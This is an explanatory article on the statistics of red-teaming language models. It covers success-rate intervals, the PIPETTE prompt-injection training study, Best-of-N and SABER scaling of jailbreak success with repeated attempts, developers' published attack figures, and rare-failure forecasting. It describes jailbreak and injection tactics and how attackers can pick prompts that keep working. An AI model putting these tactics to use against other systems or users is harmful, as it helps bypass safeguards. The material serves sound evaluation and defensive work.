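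Repeating each question removes some noise. Miller splits the variance into a part due to which questions the testers drew and a part due to the model's random behaviour on each question. Only the second part shrinks with repetition. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no number of repetitions reduces it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier results, because that changes the system under test.

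### Models with a level for each scenario

A hierarchical model estimates the overall success rate and the differences between scenarios at the same time. In a common version, the chance *p*ᵢⱼ that attack *i* succeeds in scenario *j* depends on an overall level μ and a scenario effect *u*ⱼ:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma^2)$$

A large σ means that scenarios differ greatly, so the model gives a wide interval for the overall rate even with thousands of attacks. Testers can also add effects for the attack method, the attacker or the target.

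The model also pulls extreme results from small scenarios towards the average. Bowyer and colleagues use a version in which each scenario's rate comes from a Beta distribution with mean θ and concentration *d*, which makes ρ equal to 1/(*d* + 1). If θ and *d* are known, the estimate for a scenario with *k* successes in *n* attacks is (*d*θ + *k*)/(*d* + *n*). Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 7 per cent and *d* is 9. A scenario with two successes in five attacks has a raw rate of 40 per cent and an estimate of 19 per cent. With 16 successes in 40 attacks, the raw rate is the same but the estimate is 34 per cent, because luck is less likely to produce such a high rate over 40 attacks than over five. In practice, the model has to estimate θ and *d* from the data as well.

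In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only this method achieved the stated coverage on clustered questions at every sample size. Miller's corrected standard errors still gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data.

The US government published its guidance on such models, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). For the email assistant, benchmark accuracy would correspond to its true average vulnerability to these 200 goals, which testers could measure precisely by repeating them. The attack success probability α corresponds to generalized accuracy because it covers every goal in *D*, so its interval has to be wider. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly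 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

NIST applied hierarchical models to results from 22 language models on three general benchmarks. The hierarchical models often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions, some of which testers can check. They also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of problems, but they were more consistent between attempts on one set, and their scores varied less between questions on the other. If a language model responds inconsistently to attempts at the same goal, an attacker who can try again may succeed after failing at first.

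Researchers have begun to use these models on attack data. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) fits such a model to 20,812 attack outcomes, with separate effects for the risk domain, the target model and the template behind each instruction. The study examines how the instructions given to red-teamers affect success, but it has only 45 different instructions, so its effective sample size for that question is closer to 45 than to 20,812.

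### More attacks and a weaker defence

Developers use automated tools to find prompt injections and then train the agent to resist them. A tool that finds more working attacks would presumably provide better training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when they succeed. On 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and hijacked the agent at least once on 69 per cent of the tasks. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and hijacked the agent at least once on 33 per cent.

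They then trained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for completing the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies on the same 40 AgentDojo cases against three unfamiliar attacks, one fixed in advance and two that revised their injections up to about 250 times. For each copy, He and colleagues report the highest of the three attack success rates. That rate was 19 of 40 for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 11 of 40 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

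If the two results came from separate samples of tasks, the 20-percentage-point gap would be about 1.85 standard errors. That gives a p-value of about 0.065, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if the copies were equally vulnerable. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on the normal approximation, gives about 0.11.

Both copies faced the same tasks, so a paired test is more appropriate. McNemar's test ignores tasks on which both copies had the same result and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. He and colleagues report only totals, so the exact split is unknown, but it must lie between two extremes. If the 11 tasks on which the second copy was hijacked were all among the 19 on which the first was, the split is 8 to 0 and p is 0.008. If there was no overlap, the split is 19 to 11 and p is 0.20. The result falls below the usual 0.05 threshold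 only if the second copy was hijacked on at most two tasks where the first was not. That is plausible, since tasks that are hard to defend in one copy are likely to be hard in the other, but the totals don't establish it.

Even a paired p-value would be too simple here. The highest of three noisy rates tends to exceed the highest true rate, and if the worst attack differed between copies, the test would compare a task under one attack with the same task under another. The 40 cases are also clustered, because they contain only 17 different attacker goals and all ten cases in the Slack environment share one goal.

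He et al. emphasise that the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons. But three of the four gaps were tiny: 11 tasks against 10, eight against six and, in the opposite direction, five against six. Four coin tosses would give at least three heads 31 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that a larger collection makes a defence worse. It does support the study's more cautious conclusion that finding more attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger defence.

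Their explanation is that the tools kept rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, and RL-Hammer's creators had reported that their model could meet this requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues had one language model describe how each injection worked, reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring methods, and had another model rate how well those methods explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell after the early stages of the search.

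The injections were heavily clustered by method. If 7,132 attacks were split equally among ten methods and ρ was 0.5 (the ten and the 0.5 are invented), a test made from them would provide about as much information as 20 independent attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* therefore suggests asking vendors how many distinct techniques they tested.

PIPETTE, built by He and colleagues, gives the attacking model an extra reward when it succeeds with a method it hasn't used before. It found 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. The same kind of training on these injections reduced the worst result to eight hijacked tasks out of 40, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The grader that rated the methods has not been checked against human judgment, and the researchers do not claim that narrow coverage fully explains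 the gap.

The complete system also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. On GPT-OSS-20B, the most vulnerable of the three models tested against repeatedly revised attacks, the system cut hijackings under the stronger attack from 37 to four of 40 tasks. That drop is far too large to be due to chance, but the Wilson interval for four out of 40 still runs from 4 to 23 per cent. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had worked on them against an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates apply to tasks already known to be vulnerable, not to AgentDojo as a whole. The hardened Qwen3-4B also completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 62 per cent, a difference of only three tasks out of 97.

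### Planning the number of trials

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testing bodies, recommends power analysis when choosing a benchmark. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. The guidance excludes red-team testing, but power is calculated the same way there.

To estimate a rate of about 7 per cent to within two percentage points, testers need 1.96² × 0.07 × 0.93 / 0.02², or about 625 independent goals. If they put ten attacks in each scenario and ρ is 0.1, the design effect of 1.9 raises this to about 1,190 attacks.

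Comparing two systems takes more. For 80 per cent power at the customary 5 per cent threshold, the number of independent goals per system is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing the assistant with a true rate of 7 per cent from its rival with 3 per cent takes about 460 goals for each assistant. Distinguishing 7 per cent from 6 per cent takes about 9,500 each. For He and colleagues' two copies, detecting a true gap as large as the observed one would have taken about 88 tasks per copy. With 40 tasks per copy, the chance of detecting such a gap was just under half.

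Running both systems on the same goals reduces these numbers because goals that are easy or hard for both cancel out. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' results. If the standard errors are equal and *r* is 0.5, pairing halves the number of goals required. Miller therefore recommends that reports include the paired difference and the correlation. Publishing the results goal by goal would let anyone calculate both.

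### Many systems and early stopping

A leaderboard of 13 models involves 78 pairwise comparisons. Even if all the models were equally secure, about four comparisons would, on average, appear statistically significant at the 5 per cent threshold by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so a pair would need a p-value below 0.0006. A hierarchical model often misses fewer real differences because it pulls the models' estimated success rates towards their average before ranking them.

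Selective reporting also affects results that show no successful attacks. Suppose 20 systems each have a true attack success probability of 1 per cent, and each faces 129 independent scenarios. On average, between five and six of them will finish without a successful attack. If only the developers of those systems publish their results, readers will see several perfect scores and no sign that luck played a part.

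Stopping a test as soon as the result looks convincing has a similar effect. Testers who compare two equally vulnerable systems five times as the data come in, and stop whenever p falls below 0.05, will declare a difference about 14 per cent of the time. They can keep the overall error rate at 5 per cent by fixing the five checks in advance and requiring p to be below about 0.016 at each.

Red teams often stop at the first success, which biases the estimated rate upwards. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and each team divides one success by the number of attempts it made, the teams' estimates average 4.7 per cent. If a team instead decides in advance to stop at its tenth success, and reaches it after *n* attempts, 9/(*n* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the rate.

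If a developer needs 299 trials without a successful attack to show that the success rate is below 1 per cent, they can stop at the first success, as long as they count the test as failed. Repeating the test on the unchanged system is not safe, because a system with a true rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing on each try and a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. If the developer repairs the flaw before trying again, the repaired system needs 299 new trials, including attacks that the developer didn't use to design the repair.

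## How does success grow when the attacker tries again?

The threat model for the email assistant allows the stranger five messages, but an attacker who uses a program to write and send them might make thousands of attempts. ASR@N is the share of attack goals achieved at least once in *N* attempts. It cannot fall as *N* grows. How quickly it rises depends on how much the chance of success varies between goals, and the rate for one attempt (ASR@1) doesn't show that variation.

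### From one goal to many

Take a single goal with a per-attempt success probability of *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If *p* is 5 per cent, the attacker has a 23 per cent chance of success within five attempts, 64 per cent within 20 and 99.4 per cent within 100.

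Putting a benchmark's average success rate into this formula gives too high a result if the goals differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the goals for the email assistant have a *p* of 10 per cent and the other half are impossible (invented figures). The average is again 5 per cent, so the formula predicts 64 per cent within 20 attempts and 99.4 per cent within 100. The true rates are 44 and 50 per cent, because no attempt can achieve the impossible goals. Smaller differences in difficulty also make the prediction too high. Attacks tend to achieve the easier goals first, so the goals left for later attempts are harder than average. The probability that all *N* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)^*N*, is a convex function of *p*, so its average over the goals is at least as large as its value at the average *p*.

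The average gives the right answer for an attacker who picks a new goal at random for each attempt and wants any one of them to succeed. This roughly describes a thief who would be happy with any document from any company. ASR@N describes an attacker who keeps trying for the same goal.

Testers could instead estimate *p* for each goal, apply the formula to each estimate and average the results. This is correct if the estimates are accurate, but the result tends to be too low if they come from few attempts. If *p* is 0.5 per cent for a goal, there is a 61 per cent chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the tester will then estimate *p* as zero. Yet an attacker with 1,000 attempts would achieve that goal 99 per cent of the time.

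### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate how difficulty varies across all the goals at once. Their method, SABER, starts with *n* attempts at each of *K* goals and the number of successes, *k*ᵢ, at each goal *i*.

The method assumes that the per-attempt success probabilities, written θ, follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

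$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

The average of θ is α/(α + β). Here α sets the shape of the distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues use the same letter for the attack success probability, which is a different quantity. When α is below 1, the density rises steeply as θ approaches zero, so many goals are very hard. When β is below 1, many goals are very easy.

The next step is to find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. If θ has a Beta distribution, the probability of *k* successes in *n* attempts follows the Beta–Binomial formula:

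$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k} f(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here *f*(θ) is the Beta density, scaled so that the area under it is 1. The integral averages the chance of *k* successes over goals of every difficulty. A computer searches for the α and β that maximise the product of these probabilities over all the goals. Because the fit accounts for luck, it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as probably hard rather than impossible.

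ASR@N is then 1 minus the average of (1 − θ)^*N* over the fitted distribution. The exact answer is

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large *N*, the second ratio is close to *N*^(−α), which gives the scaling law:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

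After a large number *N* of attempts, the goals still unachieved are mostly those with θ below about 1/*N*. The share of goals with θ below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*^α, so the unachieved share shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α).

Feng and colleagues set α to 0.4 and β to 4 in a simulation. The per-attempt success probability is then below 4 per cent for about half of the goals and below 0.1 per cent for 12 per cent of them. The table compares this distribution with one in which every goal's probability equals the average.

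| Attempts per goal | Goals differ (α = 0.4, β = 4) | All goals equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 52% | 85% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | almost exactly 100% |

The scaling law is an approximation, so for 20 attempts it gives 49 per cent instead of the exact 52 per cent. Feng and colleagues derive a correction for small *N* that replaces *N* with *N* + β + (α − 1)/2, which raises the estimate to 52 per cent.

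Success grows slowly once the easy goals have been achieved. With an α of 0.4, reaching 90 per cent success takes about 1,170 attempts per goal, and 95 per cent takes about 6,600. At any point, halving the share of goals not yet achieved takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 5.7 times as many if α is 0.4 and 76 times as many if α is 0.16. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that a small α makes risk grow slowly with more attempts, although they state the opposite in one passage.

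The version of SABER that usually predicted best also uses the measured success rate after *n* attempts. Dividing the scaling law at *N* by the law at *n* removes the term that contains β:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

In the example, ASR@100 is 73.6 per cent, so the predicted ASR@1000 is 1 − 0.264 × 0.1^0.4, or 89.5 per cent, which is very close to the exact value. This anchored estimator starts from a measurement, so it depends less on the Beta distribution being exactly right. Feng and colleagues' confidence interval for it allows for error in α but treats ASR@n as exact, so it will be too narrow if testers want to generalise to other goals.

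### How well the predictions held

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They combined three jailbreak methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which gave 12 set-ups. In each one, they made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true ASR@1000, then predicted it from random samples of 100 attempts per request.

The anchored estimator's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and at most six, compared with an average of 12.04 for the method that estimates each goal separately. The paper's introduction gives the average as 1.25, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, as the abstract states. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the wrong direction for a defender who wants a cautious estimate.

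Even ten attempts per request could be enough to predict ASR@50. In one set-up, Feng and colleagues used ten to predict 93.05 per cent, and the true figure was 93.3 per cent. The method that estimates each goal separately predicted 70.6 per cent. Their simulations also suggest that testers with a fixed number of attempts should usually spread them over many goals. When they simulated 10,000 attempts using the α and β from the table above, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

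The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 set-ups, was marginal in one and failed in two. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to an excess of requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. The predictions for those set-ups were still reasonably accurate. However, all the tests used one benchmark and inexpensive models, and none extrapolated beyond 1,000 attempts.

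### Methods that change places

Which of two attack methods works better can depend on the number of attempts. ADV-LLM uses a trained model to write text that it adds to the harmful request. The other method randomly changes the request's letters and capitalization. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often with one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6 per cent of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2 per cent, according to the HarmBench judge.

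The fitted distributions explain the reversal. They imply single-attempt success rates of about 27 per cent for ADV-LLM and 15 per cent for the random changes. ADV-LLM has an α of 0.16 and a β of 0.44, so it tends to work either nearly every time or almost never on a given request, and repeating it adds little. The random changes have an α of 0.37 and a β of 2.14, so more of the requests that fail at first can succeed on later attempts. A defender who ranked threats by ASR@1 would focus more on stopping ADV-LLM, even though an attacker who keeps trying would do better with the random changes.

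The random changes come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes and colleagues (2024), who had already found that success grew in a regular way. When they plotted −log(ASR@N) against *N* with both axes on a logarithmic scale, the points fell close to a straight line. This corresponds to a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b}$$

When ASR@N is close to 100 per cent, −log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to the share of goals not achieved, so the observed law is almost the same as the one Feng and colleagues derive, with *b* equal to α. Hughes and colleagues found the pattern by experiment, and the slope differed between attacks, models and judges. SABER explains the slope in terms of how many very hard goals there are.

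### Three hundred and ninety-two attempts against one

Comparing success rates measured with different numbers of attempts can make an ordinary method look exceptional. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own jailbreak on Llama 2 13B, an older chatbot. The study reported 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply.

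Huang and colleagues left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. They used 49 combinations of settings and collected eight replies with each, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search on each request, took the final string, and judged a single reply.

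If a method worked 0.56 per cent of the time on every request, 392 attempts at each would give it a success rate of 89 per cent. At 1 per cent per attempt, the rate would be 98 per cent. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better per attempt or which would succeed more often with equal numbers of attempts. GCG's 500 search steps were also a substantial effort, but only the string from the last step could count as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging 392 of the strings GCG produces during its search and counting a success if any of them works.

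They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered by collecting 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 combinations. On Llama 2 7B, the average success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20 per cent, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. More randomness made success less likely on many requests and slightly more likely on others where there had been almost no chance of it. These changes barely affected the average, but the small increases were enough for more requests to succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

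An extreme, invented case shows how large this effect can be. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, both ASR@1 and ASR@49 are 20 per cent. If every request instead succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts, ASR@1 is still 20 per cent, but ASR@49 is over 99.9 per cent.

Repeating a request without a jailbreak can succeed more often than most jailbreaks do. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and collected 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the prompts. Chu and colleagues had reported 31 per cent from one reply per prompt. With about 50 attempts, the best of the 17 jailbreaks they tested on this model reached 88 per cent, and most of the others were below 60 per cent.

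The 83 and 88 per cent figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain. A judge's false positives also accumulate over 50 attempts, and many of the prompts were not clearly harmful. The result is still a good reason to compare every new jailbreak with plain repetition, using the same model, judge and number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as an even stronger baseline.

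### Success once and success every time

Some attackers need a jailbreak to work repeatedly. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose counting a jailbreak as successful only if all of *k* evaluations find a harmful result. If attempts at one goal are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*^*k*. A jailbreak that works half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten.

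The "at least once" measure suits someone who questions a chatbot in private, can easily try again, and will recognise a useful answer. It is misleading for a criminal who builds a jailbreak into a service and sells it to customers who expect an answer every time. If a stranger sends one email to each of 10,000 users, we don't need the chance of succeeding at least once or every time, because the expected number of successes is 10,000 times the average success probability.

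Monteuuis and colleagues tested four jailbreak methods on open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 set-ups. For PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises attacks on another, the rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The ranking of the methods didn't change.

However, the fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same reply. They conclude that the judge's randomness caused the whole fall. The 12 to 24 points therefore measure how often the judge's verdict changes on borderline replies, and are weak evidence of how often a jailbreak would fail if somebody used it again. The evaluation set also had only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a run's result by ten points.

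Their second experiment matters more to an attacker who needs a prompt to work reliably. When they kept a jailbreak prompt only if it had passed ten checks in a row, instead of one, the share of prompts that later passed all ten evaluations rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. An attacker who can test prompts beforehand can therefore choose ones that are more likely to keep working.

### What developers publish

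VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four AI developers in mid-2026. Only Anthropic showed how success rates rise with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta published no such figures.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results for one and 15 attempts on Gray Swan's newer benchmark of indirect prompt injections. The last column below gives the 15-attempt success rate predicted by 1 − (1 − *p*)^15, which assumes that every case is equally hard.

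| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Over 15 attempts, attacks on all three models succeeded less often than they would if every case were equally difficult, which suggests that the models' failures are concentrated in some cases. The evidence is weakest for Opus 5, because rounding matters at such low rates. A rate reported as 0.2 per cent could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 per cent, which would predict between 2.2 and 3.7 per cent over 15 attempts. Both of Opus 5's published figures could arise if only one of the benchmark's 28 scenarios were vulnerable and 5.5 per cent of attempts in it worked.

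Anthropic defines the figures as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack within the given number of attempts. The definition doesn't specify whether each attempt is a new attack on the same scenario or a repeat of the same attack. Repeating an attack tests how consistently the model responds to it, while switching to a new one also tests whether the collection contains an attack the model is weak against. The two methods could give very different results for 15 attempts even if their rates for one attempt were identical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it includes.

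The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If all cases were equally difficult, the last two figures would be 38 and 99 per cent. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two figures predicts about 85 per cent for 100 attempts, which is also far too high.

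For such cases, Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of the goals is unbreakable. ASR@N then levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100 per cent. If 37 per cent of the goals were unbreakable and each attempt at the others worked 7.5 per cent of the time, the rates for one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent, almost exactly the published figures. This doesn't prove that any goal is unbreakable, because other distributions could fit three points equally well. A test of 100 attempts also can't reliably distinguish an impossible goal from one that can be achieved once in 100,000 attempts, which an attacker with a million attempts would almost certainly achieve.

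Anthropic's tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, show the concentration directly because Anthropic reported both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. Shade had 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Without additional safeguards, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54 per cent) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was therefore about 7.5 per cent in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

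If the 40 coding scenarios had been equally hard, Shade's success rate of 0.56 per cent per attempt would have given it at least one success in about 27 of them, rather than the actual 13. Shade adapts, so its attempts are not independent, but learning from failures would normally make success more likely.

The attempt rate and the scenario rate can also show different gaps between the same two models. In web browsing, with ten attempts per scenario and no additional safeguards, attacks succeeded in 3.7 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, a fourfold difference. But at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios for Opus 5 and in nine for Sonnet 5. The attempt rate is the better guide for a user who may encounter one hidden instruction, and the scenario rate is better for a user whom an attacker targets repeatedly.

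Safeguards that look strong against one attempt should also be tested against many. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, attacks still succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time within 200 attempts.

### When attempts are dependent or costly

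All of these formulas assume that, for a given goal, each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what happened before. A model that always gives the same reply to the same text breaks this assumption, because an attacker gains nothing by resending the same email. A developer who fixes a weakness after seeing the first few attacks also breaks it, as do attackers who learn from their failures, since their later attempts are more likely to succeed. Predictions from a small test are most reliable when the real attacker would do what the testers did, such as making the same kind of random change each time.

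The fitted α and β depend on the set of goals, as well as on the attack, the model and the judge. Feng and colleagues warn that the predictions may change if the goals do. Adding 50 very hard requests to a benchmark would lower α and flatten the curve, although the model would be no safer. When the team fitted SABER to a random 40 of the 159 requests, the average error rose only to 2.9 percentage points, but those 40 came from the same benchmark, and a criminal's goals may be easier or harder than anything in it.

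Finally, real attackers may not get all *N* attempts. Anthropic calls the threat model for its tests with adaptive attackers deliberately permissive, partly because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Suppose that a provider closes an attacker's account after any failed attempt with probability *b*. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding, *S*, is the chance of success now plus the chance of failing, keeping the account and succeeding later:

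$$S = p+(1-p)(1-b)S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)b}$$

With invented values of 1 per cent for *p* and 5 per cent for *b*, *S* is 17 per cent, however many attempts the attacker had planned. Without blocking, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Blocking reduces the attacker's chances much less when the goal is easy. If *p* is 20 per cent, *S* is 83 per cent with the same *b*.

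The protection also depends on how easily an attacker can return with another account. With ten accounts that the provider cannot link, the chance of achieving the harder goal rises from 17 to 84 per cent. A threat model that limits attempts should therefore also state how many accounts the attacker can open and what each one costs.

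## How can failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

Suppose, with invented figures, that the email assistant obeys one hidden instruction in a million, and that strangers send it a million of them. The expected number of failures is one. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

If a failure occurs once in a million trials, a test with 1,000 hidden instructions would find no failures 99.9 per cent of the time. Showing directly that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, by the bound for clean results. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about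 2,500 times a day.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed a problem it called low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a language model's output will have some property, given a known distribution of inputs, when the probability is too small for random sampling to detect. Wu and Hilton used small models that always chose the most likely next fragment of text. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each of eight input distributions. They then tested estimation methods on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, allowing each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

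Some of Wu and Hilton's methods searched for inputs that caused the rare output, then corrected the estimate for the search. Others fitted a distribution to values inside the model and extrapolated from it. Both approaches beat random sampling, and searching worked better than extrapolating. But Wu and Hilton also describe a case in which searching must fail. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a code, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code. The probability of that code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

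### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. One message in a million might fool an email assistant every time while the others never do, or every message might fool it once in a million attempts. In the first case, an attacker who finds a message that works will succeed the first time he sends it. In the second, no message works better than any other, so he needs about 693,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

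The two cases also call for different tests. Sending one message repeatedly will not reveal that a different message always works, and sending many messages once each is a slow way to learn that they all work occasionally. Wu and Hilton's models always gave the same output for a given input, so only the inputs could be rare. Most deployed models choose their words partly at random, so both the input and the output can be rare.

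### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study failures caused by rare inputs. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, *p*, which is the probability that a single attempt elicits the failure. Two queries can both get safe replies in a test even if *p* is one in a billion for one and one in 1,000 for the other. Measuring *p* therefore shows how close the test came to a failure. The aim is to use these measurements to forecast the highest *p* among a much larger number, *n*, of future queries.

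They first convert each *p* to a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with *p*. It is about −2.2 when *p* is one in 10,000, 0.4 when *p* is 50 per cent and 2.3 when *p* is 90 per cent. Every score corresponds to a *p* between 0 and 100 per cent, so an extrapolated score always converts to a valid probability.

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

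$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. They estimate *a* and *b* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in *n* exceeds, *Q*(*n*), is the point where *S* equals 1/*n*:

$$-\log n = aQ(n)+b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The paper prints log *n* − *b* in its version of the last formula, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Converting the score back to a probability gives

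$$p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q(n)}} \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad -\log p(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore divides −log *p* by the same number. For example, suppose the line for a test of 1,000 queries passes through a *p* of one in a million for the top 1 per cent of queries and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1 per cent. Then *a* is about −5.68, *b* is about −19.5, and each tenfold increase in *n* divides −log *p* by 1.5.

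| Queries, *n* | −log *p* | *p* exceeded by one query in *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

With the sign as printed in the paper, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be over 99 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families. One is the Gumbel, whose cumulative distribution is exp(−*e*^(−(*x*−μ)/β)). Far into the tail, the chance of exceeding *x* is approximately *e*^(−(*x*−μ)/β), so its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy with language model training, where error falls as a power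 of the effort spent. Taking the best of *n* queries is also a kind of effort. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it, so the evidence has to come from how accurate the forecasts are.

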